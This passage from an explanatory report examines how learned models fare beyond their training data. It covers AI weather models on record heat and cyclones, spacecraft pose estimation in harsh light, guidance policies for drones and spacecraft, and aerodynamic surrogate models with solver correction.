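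The ranking therefore depends on how a score weighs misses against false alarms, and neither of the two scores here weighs them neutrally. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on days when records were broken. It did worst at longer lead times on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the models distinguished likely records from unlikely ones about equally well, although Pangu-Weather did somewhat worse. The models differed mainly in how extreme their forecasts were. If that is right, a forecaster who knows that GraphCast underestimates heat could catch more records by issuing warnings at a lower predicted temperature.

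This seems to conflict with the first study, in which HRES stayed ahead after similar adjustments. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), even found that GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record levels. That paper used grid cells six times as wide, which may smooth out local peaks. It also corrected each model's forecasts using outcomes from the test year, which no forecaster has in advance, so the result is about the models' potential.

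### Averaging or missing data?

Missing data are only one possible reason for the mild forecasts. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature in five days is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, its best forecast is 39 °C, even if its training data contain thousands of 42 °C days. HRES calculates one possible outcome, so it can predict 42 °C.

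Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short-range forecasts, where averaging should matter least because the possible outcomes differ little. This suggests that averaging is not the whole explanation, but a better test would change only the training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained separate versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, while others excluded tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale, either worldwide or in one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The researchers tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018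 to 2023.

Sun and colleagues report that all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual average score did not reveal that one had no strong cyclones in its training data. That version could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. It trained on plenty of weaker cyclones but did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. Because the versions differed in their training data, averaging alone cannot explain the failure.

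The versions that lacked strong storms in only one basin did better. Sun and colleagues consider this a promising sign that the model can apply what it learns from strong storms in one region to storms elsewhere. A dataset with no Category 5 storms in the Atlantic may therefore still be useful there if it includes some from the Pacific.

This may explain how AI models forecast an unprecedented storm in Dubai. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, still predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation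 versus Translocation*, attributed the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. They call this translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolation to an event with no precedent anywhere.

The Dubai flood is a single case that researchers chose because the rain fell, so it doesn't show how often the same models predict desert floods that never come. Translocation also seems unreliable. Many of the temperatures in the record test must have occurred in other places or months, but the learned models still underestimated them.

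Learned models can also predict the place and time of an extreme correctly while underestimating its strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which learned models predicted the front's arrival better than operational physical models three to four days ahead, but failed to reproduce the abruptness of the change. The researchers who conducted the study suspected that the learned models had moved the front at the speed typical of past fronts, which happened to be about right. The same reliance on past fronts may have kept the models from predicting what was unusual about this one.

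### Do newer models still have the problem?

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on only two years of data. Newer models have probably closed the gap for record heat, though not for the peak winds of tropical cyclones.

The main change is that many newer models are probabilistic. They produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome, so they don't have to average a hot outcome and a mild one into a single temperature in between. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It again defines records by the 1979–2017 data.

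Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts. The share was 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Their ensembles were slightly larger (56 and 64 forecasts), which lowers the share a little. On the days with records, the average of the learned models' forecasts was off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, and the average of ECMWF's forecasts was off by 2.8 to 4.1.

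Wessel and colleagues corrected much of the physical ensemble's deficit with a standard statistical adjustment fitted to 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every ECMWF forecast fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned models. The learned models still gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records, which measures the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 21% better than ECMWF's for GenCast and 24% better for WeatherNext 2. The adjustment improved ECMWF's score by 14%.

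These results depend on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models performed clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis. With ERA5 as the truth, the ranking varied with the measure and the time of day. Weather stations are a more independent check, and at 5,778 of them the learned models still performed better, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's forecasts.

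In tests covering one year and one variable, the newer models still missed many records, but fewer than the physical ensemble did. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still extrapolate poorly. They compared ensembles with ensembles, so they did not repeat the comparison that HRES won, which they consider unfair to models that predict an average.

The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases they could compare for 2025. But FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak, especially at short and medium range, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value on average.

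ERA5 contains many strong cyclones but underestimates their maximum winds. Developers further trained FGN and GenCast on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the models' predicted storms still resembled ERA5's more closely. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training on ERA5 still influenced the models, although their comparison cannot prove it. Training on more ERA5 cyclones would presumably repeat the error.

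Better records of the same storms may help more. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model trained on atmospheric analyses and a cyclone database. Its developers report more accurate intensity forecasts than those of HAFS, a specialised regional physical model, even though WeatherNext Cyclones uses much coarser input data. If independent tests confirm this, earlier models underestimated wind speeds more because of their training data than because of their coarse grids.

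Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose adjusting the starting conditions of real storms to simulate ones that have never happened. By slightly changing those of Hurricane Fiona (2022), they produced a storm that turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses. Messori and colleagues regard training on simulations of warmer climates as a promising way to improve forecasts of unprecedented weather, but say it remains largely untested.

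More evidence supports combining the two kinds of model. Messori and colleagues review a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a regional physical model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied its boundary conditions. When a global physical model supplied them, the limit was three days. This is again a single flood, but the combination uses the strengths of both kinds of model, since learned models are good at predicting where large weather systems will be and physical models are better at predicting how intense they become.

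## How do guidance and navigation models perform in unfamiliar conditions?

Guidance and navigation models often fail in conditions that their training did not cover, even when they are almost perfect in familiar ones. Larger networks and more varied training have recently prevented much of this drop in performance, although most of the evidence comes from simulators and laboratories.

A self-steering vehicle uses perception to estimate where it and its target are, often from camera images. Guidance then uses those estimates to choose commands, such as a thrust or a rate of turn. Engineers call the rule for choosing commands a policy, and it is now often a neural network.

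Each task has its own training data and therefore its own gaps. Glare affects a policy that receives positions as numbers only if it makes those numbers wrong. A drone's camera model may find every gate on a new racetrack while its policy, trained on a single track, turns the wrong way. If developers report only the whole vehicle's success rate, nobody can tell which part failed.

### A satellite in harsh light

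A spacecraft sent to repair or remove a dead satellite must first work out the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). A camera is a light and cheap sensor for this, but developers can't photograph the satellite thousands of times before the mission, so they train pose models on rendered images. Real images from orbit look different, because no air scatters the sunlight. Shadows are black, and metal in direct sun is overexposed.

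Stanford University and the European Space Agency created the SPEED+ dataset to measure the effect of this difference. It has 59,960 rendered images of the Tango satellite and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a half-scale model of it. For 6,740 of the photographs (the "lightbox" set), diffuse light panels imitated sunlight reflected from the Earth. For the other 2,791 (the "sunlamp" set), an arc lamp imitated direct sunlight.

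The main measure is the rotation error, the angle of the single turn that would bring the estimated orientation into line with the true one. If *R* is the true rotation matrix and *R̂* the estimate, then

rotation error = arccos[(tr(*R̂*ᵀ*R*) − 1)/2]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An error of 1° misplaces a point one metre from the axis of the turn by less than 2 cm, and an error of 11° misplaces it by 19 cm. Random guesses would be wrong by about 126° on average.

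In *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, Park and D'Amico (2023) trained a network called SPNv2 on the rendered images alone. Its mean rotation error was 0.99° on held-out rendered images, 6.48° on the lightbox photographs and 11.07° on the sunlamp photographs. The held-out images shared the training set's unrealistic lighting, so testing on them did not reveal that the error would be about eleven times as high in simulated direct sun.

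Results on rendered images were also a poor guide to which design was best. Park and D'Amico tried a second version of the same size that differed only in how it rescaled its internal signals. The two versions' errors differed by at most a quarter of a degree on rendered images. On the sunlamp photographs, the second version's error was 28.04°, about two and a half times that of the first.

Much of SPNv2's accuracy on photographs came from random changes that Park and D'Amico made to the rendered images during training. The table shows the mean rotation error as they added one kind of change after another. (The figures leave out between 3 and 60 images per test for which the network gave an impossible position.)

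| Changes to the rendered images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur and noise | 21.0° | 60.5° |
| … and erased patches | 20.7° | 74.3° |
| … and artificial sun flare | 8.6° | 27.0° |
| … and altered style and texture | 6.4° | 10.9° |

None of these steps added photographs to the training data. Erasing patches of the images, to imitate parts lost in deep shadow, increased the error on sunlamp images when used alone. Adding artificial flare and altered textures then removed most of that error. More variation therefore does not always help, and developers need some realistic test images to find out which kinds do.

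Laboratory photographs are themselves a substitute for photographs taken in space. Park and D'Amico also tested SPNv2 on 25 photographs of Tango from its mission. The model's mean rotation error was 5.2°, lower than in the laboratory, but its position estimates were off by 1.57 m on average, compared with about 0.2 m in the laboratory. Both mission averages are imprecise because they come from only 25 images.

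### Larger models and the images they still get wrong

In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) report the lowest rotation errors they know of on both sets of photographs, without training on any photographs from either set.

The method starts with an image cropped around the satellite. A network marks the likely positions of 11 known points on the satellite's surface, and a geometric solver then calculates the pose that would put those points where the network marked them. The solver uses well-established mathematics, so the remaining error comes from points the network misplaced.

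Church and Nikolian adapted DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta with 840 million parameters, using about 48,000 rendered images. Their best result came from combining three such models, each of which processed every image at four rotations. They compared this with a 22-million-parameter baseline in the style of earlier work. The table also includes SPNv2 and KRN, an older network that Park and D'Amico used for comparison. All four were trained only on rendered images.

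| Model | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRN | – | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| SPNv2 (Park and D'Amico) | 0.99° | 6.48° | 11.07° |
| Small baseline (Church and Nikolian) | – | 3.60° | 5.19° |
| Best model (Church and Nikolian) | – | 1.17° | 1.56° |

As errors have fallen, the gap in performance between diffuse light and direct sun has narrowed. Church and Nikolian give no figure for rendered images, so the size of their remaining simulation gap is unknown.

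Their control experiments suggest that the improvement needed both a large pretrained network and further training on the satellite. When they left a 300-million-parameter version of DINOv3 unchanged and trained only the final layers, its errors were 15.5° and 24.5°. A modern pretrained network as small as the baseline did worse than the baseline, even after they adapted it.

A few very large errors raise these averages. Tango is nearly symmetrical, and a network sometimes marks the points as if the satellite were mirrored. Church and Nikolian count any rotation error above 30° as a flip. The small baseline flipped on 1.5% of the lightbox images and 2.1% of the sunlamp images. Without those images, its mean errors would have been 2.20° and 3.21°, so about one image in fifty produced roughly 40% of the average error. The best model failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs. For a spacecraft a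 few metres from its target, having fewer flips probably matters more than the lower average error.

The failures often occur on images that are almost black or saturated with glare. A low confidence score usually gives some warning of them. In one 840-million-parameter model, the average confidence score was about 0.9 on correct images and between 0.3 and 0.4 on flipped ones. Discarding the 2% of images with the lowest confidence scores removed every flip. The Air Force's target-recognition program, by contrast, had high confidence even though it was mostly wrong.

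The 2% figure may be optimistic. Church and Nikolian chose it after seeing the results, and it is based on about 15 flips. The photographs also show the satellite in random poses, whereas in a real approach bad light may last for many consecutive images. A rule that discards 2% of images could then leave the spacecraft without an estimate for a long time.

Other details of the test favoured the model. Church and Nikolian made the crops using the satellite's known position, whereas SPNv2 had to find the satellite in the whole image. They also chose some settings using the test photographs, because SPEED+ has no separate set for choosing them. As a check, they chose the settings for a single model on the even-numbered photographs and scored it on the odd-numbered ones. The errors were 1.22° and 1.52°, so the choice of settings made little difference. But both halves came from the same laboratory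 and showed the same satellite. The method also requires the satellite's exact shape in advance.

### Scarce data or a lost signal?

A camera-based model can fail in direct sun because it was trained on too few examples of it or because the image no longer contains the information the model needs. More data helps only in the first case. Developers can tell the two apart by training a model on images from the difficult condition and testing it on new images from the same condition. If the error falls sharply, the images did contain the information.

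Park and D'Amico report such a test with KRN, which had an error of 81.0° on the sunlamp photographs after training on rendered images. Training it instead on four fifths of the sunlamp photographs and testing it on the rest, repeated until every photograph had been tested once, gave an error of 5.33°. The same procedure on the lightbox photographs gave 6.15°. Direct sun was therefore no harder than diffuse light for a model that had trained on it, and most of the original error came from the training data.

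In *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026) used 400 laboratory photographs of Tango in diffuse light to build a neural radiance field, a learned three-dimensional model that can produce views from new angles. They then trained SPNv2 on the photographs and 48,000 generated views. When the views kept the original lighting, the rotation error was 7.55° on the lightbox photographs but 25.62° on the sunlamp ones. When the researchers varied the light and colour of the views, the errors fell to 4.80° and 9.01°.

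They repeated the experiment with 400 sunlamp photographs. The table gives the pose score, where lower is better. The score is the rotation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance.

| Training photographs | Lightbox score | Sunlamp score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in diffuse light | 0.109 | 0.191 |
| 400 in direct sun | 0.291 | 0.096 |

Each model did best in the light it had trained on. The comparison is slightly uneven because the sunlamp test images, unlike the lightbox ones, came from the same set as the training images. Even so, the reversal would be hard to explain if glare had destroyed the information in the images.

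The 400 diffuse-light photographs were also about as useful as a far larger set of renderings. When Legrand and colleagues trained SPNv2 on 48,000 ordinary rendered images, with the same variation in light and colour, its errors were 6.75° and 8.96°. The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same laboratory as the test images. But they were useless without generated views, since a network trained on them alone was wrong by about 80°.

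The last 13 failures in the Church and Nikolian study may be different, because an almost black image contains little to learn from. But all three models failed on only one image in each kind of light, so at least one model got each of the other images right. This suggests that those images contain some usable signal, though a model that must choose between two mirrored poses will sometimes be right by luck. Settling the question would take a test with many more images this dark or overexposed, which nobody has run.

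If the signal really is lost, a spacecraft can wait for better light, use a different exposure or carry another sensor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, avoids some lighting problems but adds weight and uses power. Church and Nikolian cite a docking lidar that weighs at least 12 kg and needs about 71 watts.

The distinction between scarce training data and unusable sensor input is just as important for road vehicles. A dataset may contain few examples of night driving, but a headlamp shining into the lens can also hide a pedestrian completely. When a car that relies on cameras crashes in fog, investigators cannot tell from the weather alone whether the model lacked foggy examples, the camera received no usable image, or something else failed, such as the braking. To blame the dataset, they would have to show that the recorded images contained enough information to avoid the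 crash. Separate error rates for night, rain and fog would not settle the question either, because missing examples and unusable images raise the error rate in the same condition.

### Steering from unfamiliar positions

Developers train guidance policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, a slow but accurate solver calculates many good trajectories, and a network learns to reproduce the solver's commands. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error in a simulator that rewards success.

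The developer of a guidance or navigation model chooses the range of starting positions, opponents or routes used in training, so gaps in that range are easier to list than gaps in a collection of photographs. They can also be more dangerous, because the model's commands determine its next inputs. A small mistake can carry the vehicle into conditions the training never covered, where the next mistake may be larger.

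A simulation study shows that a held-out test can reveal little about how a model performs in unfamiliar conditions. In *Real-time optimal control for attitude-constrained solar sailcrafts via neural networks*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to steer a solar sail, a spacecraft pushed by sunlight, from Earth's orbit to that of Mars. They calculated 18,324 trajectories, which yielded about 6.4 million examples, and shuffled the examples before splitting them into training and test sets. Neighbouring points on one trajectory could therefore fall into both sets. Unsurprisingly, the networks did about as well on the test set as on the training set.

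Wang and colleagues then started the simulated sail from 30 random states outside the training data, and it reached its target from 20. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. They give the final error only for the 20 successes, which were very accurate. They do not explain the 10 failures, and some of those starts may have been difficult for any method.

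Performance also depends on which condition is unfamiliar. In *Cooperative Guidance Strategy for Active Defense Spacecraft with Imperfect Information*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated spacecraft to evade a pursuer. The policy did better than a classical guidance rule until the pursuer could accelerate harder than the one in training. Beyond that point the policy no longer performed well enough, although the classical rule also declined. Changes in how quickly the pursuer responded to commands had little effect on the policy but a large effect on the classical rule. The researchers describe the policy as adaptive to the pursuer's maximum acceleration, but their results support this only up to the value used in training.

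### Racing drones on new tracks

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested whether a policy could fly a racing drone through the gates of a track it had not trained on. Their work included both simulated and real flights. In simulation, policies trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks. An earlier method that adjusts the training tracks as the policy improves succeeded on 2.4%. Their own policy, which trained on many tracks at once, succeeded on 69.8%.

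The single-track policies had in effect memorised one flight path. In one test, Green and colleagues added a gate exactly on the path a policy already flew. The drone could have passed through it without changing course, but the gate changed the policy's input and the drone crashed. On an unfamiliar track, another policy turned right when it should not have.

To train the more general policy, the researchers generated tracks by drawing a smooth curve through space and placing gates along it. Whenever the policy stopped improving on a track, the software replaced it with a new one, about 3,000 times in all. When the researchers placed the gates at random instead, the best score, calculated as the success rate divided by the lap time, fell by half. Many random tracks are impossible to fly or provide little useful training, so the number of different tracks is a poor measure of how much the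 policy can learn from them.

The researchers then flew the general policy on a real drone around four human-designed tracks, and it completed all of them. Its laps took 3% to 11% longer than in simulation. This is good evidence that the policy works outside the simulator, but weaker evidence that it works on any track, because a policy that could fly only 70% of tracks would still complete four randomly chosen ones about a quarter of the time.

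In simulation, the general policy was also slower, taking between 9% and 37% longer to lap those four tracks than policies trained specifically for each one. A team that will race on only one track is still better off training on that track.

These flights tested guidance more than perception, because the policy received the drone's motion and the relative positions of the gates as numbers. Green and colleagues also trained an image-based version, which completed 60.8% of unseen tracks in simulation. In its images, the next gate was brightest and later gates were progressively dimmer, unlike real gates.

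*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) shows that varying one part of the training environment may not prepare a policy for changes in another. Its camera-based policy trained on a fixed track with randomly placed obstacles. The policy handles new obstacle arrangements and small shifts in the gates but fails on new track layouts. Calling such a policy "robust" is misleading unless the condition is named.

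Unfamiliar conditions can also come from the vehicle itself. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports real flights by a drone that steered using its own camera. The drone completed all 15 of its five-lap flights, five on each of three small tracks, not counting one that was aborted because of a fault in the flight plan. One of the 15 flights used a partly charged battery, which made the average lap on that track slower and the lap times more variable. The drone still finished, but a single flight cannot show how weak a battery it could tolerate.

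### Coverage in what the model receives

The added gate in the Green and colleagues test shows why developers should measure a policy's coverage by its inputs. The drone flew nowhere new, but the policy received numbers that had no precedent. Conversely, every turn of a new track may produce familiar inputs for a policy that receives only the next two gates, relative to the drone, if it has flown similar pairs of gates elsewhere.

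A model can give a wrong command even when its inputs are familiar. Suppose a docking policy receives only the direction of its target and the rate at which that direction changes. A target twice as far away and drifting sideways twice as fast produces the same input, but the spacecraft needs twice the change in speed to match it. If all the training targets were at the shorter distance, the policy will command too little thrust at first for the farther one. As in the earlier example with two slopes, the model lacks an input that distinguishes the two cases.

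Comparing a policy's inputs with its training data will also miss some errors in perception. When a pose model mirrors the satellite, the policy receives a wrong orientation that still resembles its training data. Church and Nikolian found that a check for implausible distances would have caught only one flip in each lighting condition, because the others had plausible distances. Comparing consecutive estimates might catch more, since a satellite cannot turn over between one image and the next.

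## How do engineering design models perform on unfamiliar designs?

Engineering design models can be as accurate on some unfamiliar designs as on familiar ones, and several times less accurate on others. Accuracy depends more on whether the training data contain the physical effects that govern a design's performance than on how unusual the design looks. Design also has a problem that weather forecasting lacks, because designers deliberately search for unusual designs, often using the model itself, whereas forecasters don't choose when record heat occurs.

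### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a learned model that quickly approximates the output of a slow physical simulation. In aerodynamics, the simulation is usually computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the air around a shape into small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion for all of them together. One run can take hours, and a designer may want to compare thousands of shapes, so engineers simulate a sample, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to estimate the rest.

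Simulations take a lot of computing time, so the training data has gaps. For *Airfoil2Vec*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Savarino and colleagues (2026) simulated 907 wing sections for cars at 11 angles each, which took about 16,000 CPU-hours. Every simulation used the same airspeed and Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. Covering ten Reynolds numbers equally well would have taken about 160,000 CPU-hours.

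### How an optimiser selects errors

An optimiser is a program that generates designs, scores them, and bases new designs on the best ones. If the scores come from a surrogate, a design can score highly because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates its performance.

Suppose an optimiser is searching 100 candidate designs for one with low drag. Ninety resemble the surrogate model's training data, and the other ten are unfamiliar and have slightly higher drag. The surrogate's errors follow a bell curve and average zero in both groups, but they vary ten times as much on the unfamiliar designs.

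| | Designs | True drag | Standard deviation of error | Lowest predicted drag, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 100 | 1 | 97.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 105 | 10 | 89.6 |

About nine searches in ten select an unfamiliar design, even though all ten unfamiliar designs are worse than any familiar one. The surrogate's average absolute error across the 100 candidates is only 1.5 counts, but its prediction for the winning design is about 15 counts too low. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

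A longer search makes the error larger. With ten times as many candidates in the same mix, the lowest predicted drag among the unfamiliar designs falls to about 80, while that design's actual drag is still 105. The example assumes that errors are independent, but real surrogates make similar errors on similar shapes, so an optimiser that finds one underestimate of drag can often find a larger one nearby.

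Engineers can run the full simulation on the design the optimiser selects, which shows whether the surrogate overestimated its performance. They do not simulate the rejected designs, so they will not find a good one that the optimiser discarded because the surrogate underestimated it.

### Airfoils from real searches

Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, measured how far real design searches stray from the training data. Their corpus contains 99,569 flow states (solved airflows) for 28,589 airfoils, or wing sections. Most are supercritical airfoils, designed for flight just below the speed of sound, where the air over a wing can become supersonic and then slow abruptly in a shock wave. They set aside a tenth of the corpus for ordinary validation. For a harder test, they collected 3,409 airfoils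 that optimisers had tried during design tasks and simulated 20,052 flow states for them.

Each airfoil's distance from the training set was measured as the average gap between its surface and those of its five nearest neighbours in that set. By definition, 5% of the training airfoils were beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances, compared with 10.2% of the validation airfoils and 98.1% of the optimisers' airfoils. The median distance for the optimisers' airfoils was about 35 times that for the validation airfoils. But their speeds and angles to the airflow were all within the corpus's ranges, so checking only the flow conditions would have found nothing unusual.

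A large distance from the training data need not mean a large error. Tang, Lei and Zhang (2026), in *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction*, tested a surrogate that they trained on a different collection of 45,000 samples. Its mean drag error was 7.5 counts on held-out samples from that collection and 28.5 counts on airfoils from an optimiser's path. Its mean lift error was 18 times as high on the optimiser's airfoils. The shapes may not account for all of the increase, because the optimiser's airfoils all had to produce the same lift, while the training samples were spread evenly over a range of angles of attack.

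### Newton–Krylov correction

Lei and colleagues accept that the surrogate will be wrong on such shapes and use its prediction as a starting point for the CFD solver. The procedure has five steps:

1. The surrogate predicts the whole flow *U*: the density, velocity, pressure and a turbulence variable in each of 25,536 cells.
2. The solver puts these values into its equations and calculates the residual *R*(*U*), the amount by which the equations fail to balance in each cell. A correct solution has a residual of zero.
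3. The solver looks for the change Δ*U* that would cancel the residual if the equations were linear near the prediction. This means solving *J*Δ*U* = −*R*(*U*), where the matrix *J* describes how each residual responds to each variable.
4. *J* has more than 100,000 rows and columns, so the solver never writes it out. A Krylov method builds an approximate Δ*U* from products of *J* with trial directions *v*. Each product needs only one more residual, because *Jv* ≈ [*R*(*U* + *εv*) − *R*(*U*)]/*ε* for a small number *ε*.
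5. The solver adds all or part of Δ*U* to the flow and returns to step 2. It stops when the residual is at most 10⁻⁸ of its value for a uniform flow, or when it has used its allotted number of updates.

Without the Krylov part, this is Newton's method, which is very fast from a good starting point but can fail from a bad one. For the equation arctan *x* = 0, whose solution is 0, the first three steps give −0.57, 0.12 and −0.001 when starting from 1, but −3.5, 14 and −279 when starting from 2.

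Lei and colleagues found the same sensitivity on one difficult airfoil. The Newton–Krylov method converged in 14 updates and 5.6 seconds when it started from the surrogate's prediction. A conventional method, which approaches the steady flow through many small steps, needed 12,883 updates and 453 seconds from the same prediction. But the Newton–Krylov method failed when it started from a uniform flow or from a partly finished conventional run, even though that run's residual was less than half the surrogate's. The surrogate's predictions were better starting points because they generally had the overall pattern right, including the position of the shock.

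### The cases that stay wrong

The table shows the drag errors, in counts, on the optimisers' airfoils before and after up to 15 updates. Lei and colleagues tested two surrogates, one that predicts the flow in one step and one that predicts it in five.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step surrogate | 24.7 | 12.4 | 53.4 |
| Single-step, corrected | 5.6 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
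| Five-step surrogate | 14.8 | 7.5 | 28.5 |
| Five-step, corrected | 2.9 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

For the five-step surrogate, correction reduced the median error nearly 8,000-fold but the mean error only fivefold. Nine in ten corrected cases have an error of at most 0.014 counts, so almost all of the mean error comes from the remaining tenth. Errors in that tenth must average about 29 counts, twice the surrogate's mean error before correction, and reporting only the median would have hidden them.

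Lei and colleagues also applied some of the updates before the surrogate's last step. This reduced the largest residuals but left the mean drag error at 2.9 counts. The remaining errors may lie mainly around shocks. In a separate series of shapes that gradually turned a standard airfoil into a thick ellipse, the corrected pressures closely matched CFD for most of the series, but an error remained near the ellipse's shock.

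The solver provides a warning that a surrogate alone lacks, because a flow that has not converged has a residual above the threshold. The summary figures do not show whether every badly wrong case had such a residual.

The correction also improved two actual optimisations, each of which began with a well-known airfoil and minimised its average drag at three speeds. To save time, Lei and colleagues allowed at most six updates per flow. For the designs selected in the final round, the gap between the drag that the optimiser used and the drag from full CFD fell from 11.8 to 1.7 counts in one task and from 10.0 to 0.4 in the other. A round of 32 designs took 29 seconds with the surrogate alone, 70 seconds with correction and 1,080 seconds with full CFD. (The corrected version used a graphics processor as well as the 72 processor cores that CFD used.)

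A small three-dimensional test used 24 flying-wing aircraft whose outlines lay outside the training range. Correction also reduced the median error in the predicted flow to almost nothing in this test, but the airfoil results show that a low median doesn't rule out large errors on some designs.

The method makes the prediction agree with the solver, so more updates cannot remove errors in the solver's turbulence model.

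Tang and colleagues tried a correction that needs less computation because it does not run the solver. Two more neural networks rebuilt the parts of the predicted flow with the highest residuals and the parts around shocks. This added a quarter of a second and lowered the mean drag error on the optimiser's airfoils from 28.5 to 16.8 counts, still more than twice the error on familiar airfoils. Some errors around shocks again remained.

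### New shapes and new surroundings

Airfoil datasets vary the shape but usually keep its surroundings the same. *AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from NVIDIA, varies both. It includes 3,815 simulated flows around seven families of shapes, including cars, aircraft, machine parts and random blobs, in eight kinds of enclosure (the simulated region of air and its inlets, outlets and walls). The enclosure can matter more than the shape. For example, adding a second inlet to the box around one car raised the force coefficient along the main flow from 0.026 to 0.55.

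The best model, ISLA, had a mean velocity error of 8.2% of the inlet speed on a random split of the flows that settled to a stable average. Assuming that the air keeps its inlet velocity everywhere gives an error of 44.0%. Refining the simulation's mesh changed the velocities by 1.4%, so ISLA was much less accurate than the solver even on familiar problems.

Sharpe and colleagues then removed whole categories from the training data. For each category, they compared a model trained without it to one trained on the random split, using the same flows. The table shows the first model's velocity error divided by the second's. GeoTransolver is an alternative model.

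| Category removed from training | ISLA | GeoTransolver | Flows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 1.0 | 1.1 | 147 |
| Machine parts | 1.0 | 0.9 | 30 |
| Reynolds numbers of a million or more | 1.8 | 1.3 | 190 |
| All enclosures except boxes | 3.8 | 2.4 | 133 |
| Boxes with two inlets | 8.4 | 3.6 | 87 |

Removing a kind of enclosure from the training data hurt ISLA's accuracy far more than removing a family of shapes, which made almost no difference. In enclosures that were not boxes, ISLA's mean error was 25.7% of the inlet speed, slightly worse than the 23.8% error from assuming that the air flowed undisturbed.

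A missing input does not by itself explain this failure, because both models received the position, type and prescribed values of every boundary. Without those inputs, GeoTransolver's error on the random split was 89.8% instead of 15.2%. But an input is useful only if the training data show how its values affect the flow. With the two-inlet boxes removed, the data presumably contained few or no examples of separate streams meeting, so the models had no basis for predicting the result.

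The high Reynolds numbers were also outside the training range, but they reduced accuracy much less, probably because the models had already trained on turbulent flows. The flow over most of the shapes became almost entirely turbulent at a lower Reynolds number, about 200,000.

In the shape test, a model that trained without blobs still trained on six other families of shapes in the same enclosures, so the result does not show that a model trained only on cars could predict the flow around an aircraft. The comparison for machine parts is based on only 30 flows.

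More data of the same kind can still help within a single family of designs. Sharpe and colleagues trained another model, Transolver, on DrivAerML, a set of about 500 variations on one car at one Reynolds number. With 400 training cases, increasing the model from 20 million to 354 million parameters changed the error by 2.6%, less than the difference between random seeds. Four times as much computing lowered the error by about 4%. Doubling the training cases from 100 to 200, and again to 400, lowered the error by about 12% each time.

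At that point they had used all the training cases. A fitted curve suggests that unlimited cases would lower the error by at most 21% from the best result, although a curve with no lower limit fits the larger training sets better. Every added case was another version of the same car in the same surroundings, so the results give no reason to expect that 400 more like them would improve predictions for a truck in a tunnel.

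### Atoms away from equilibrium

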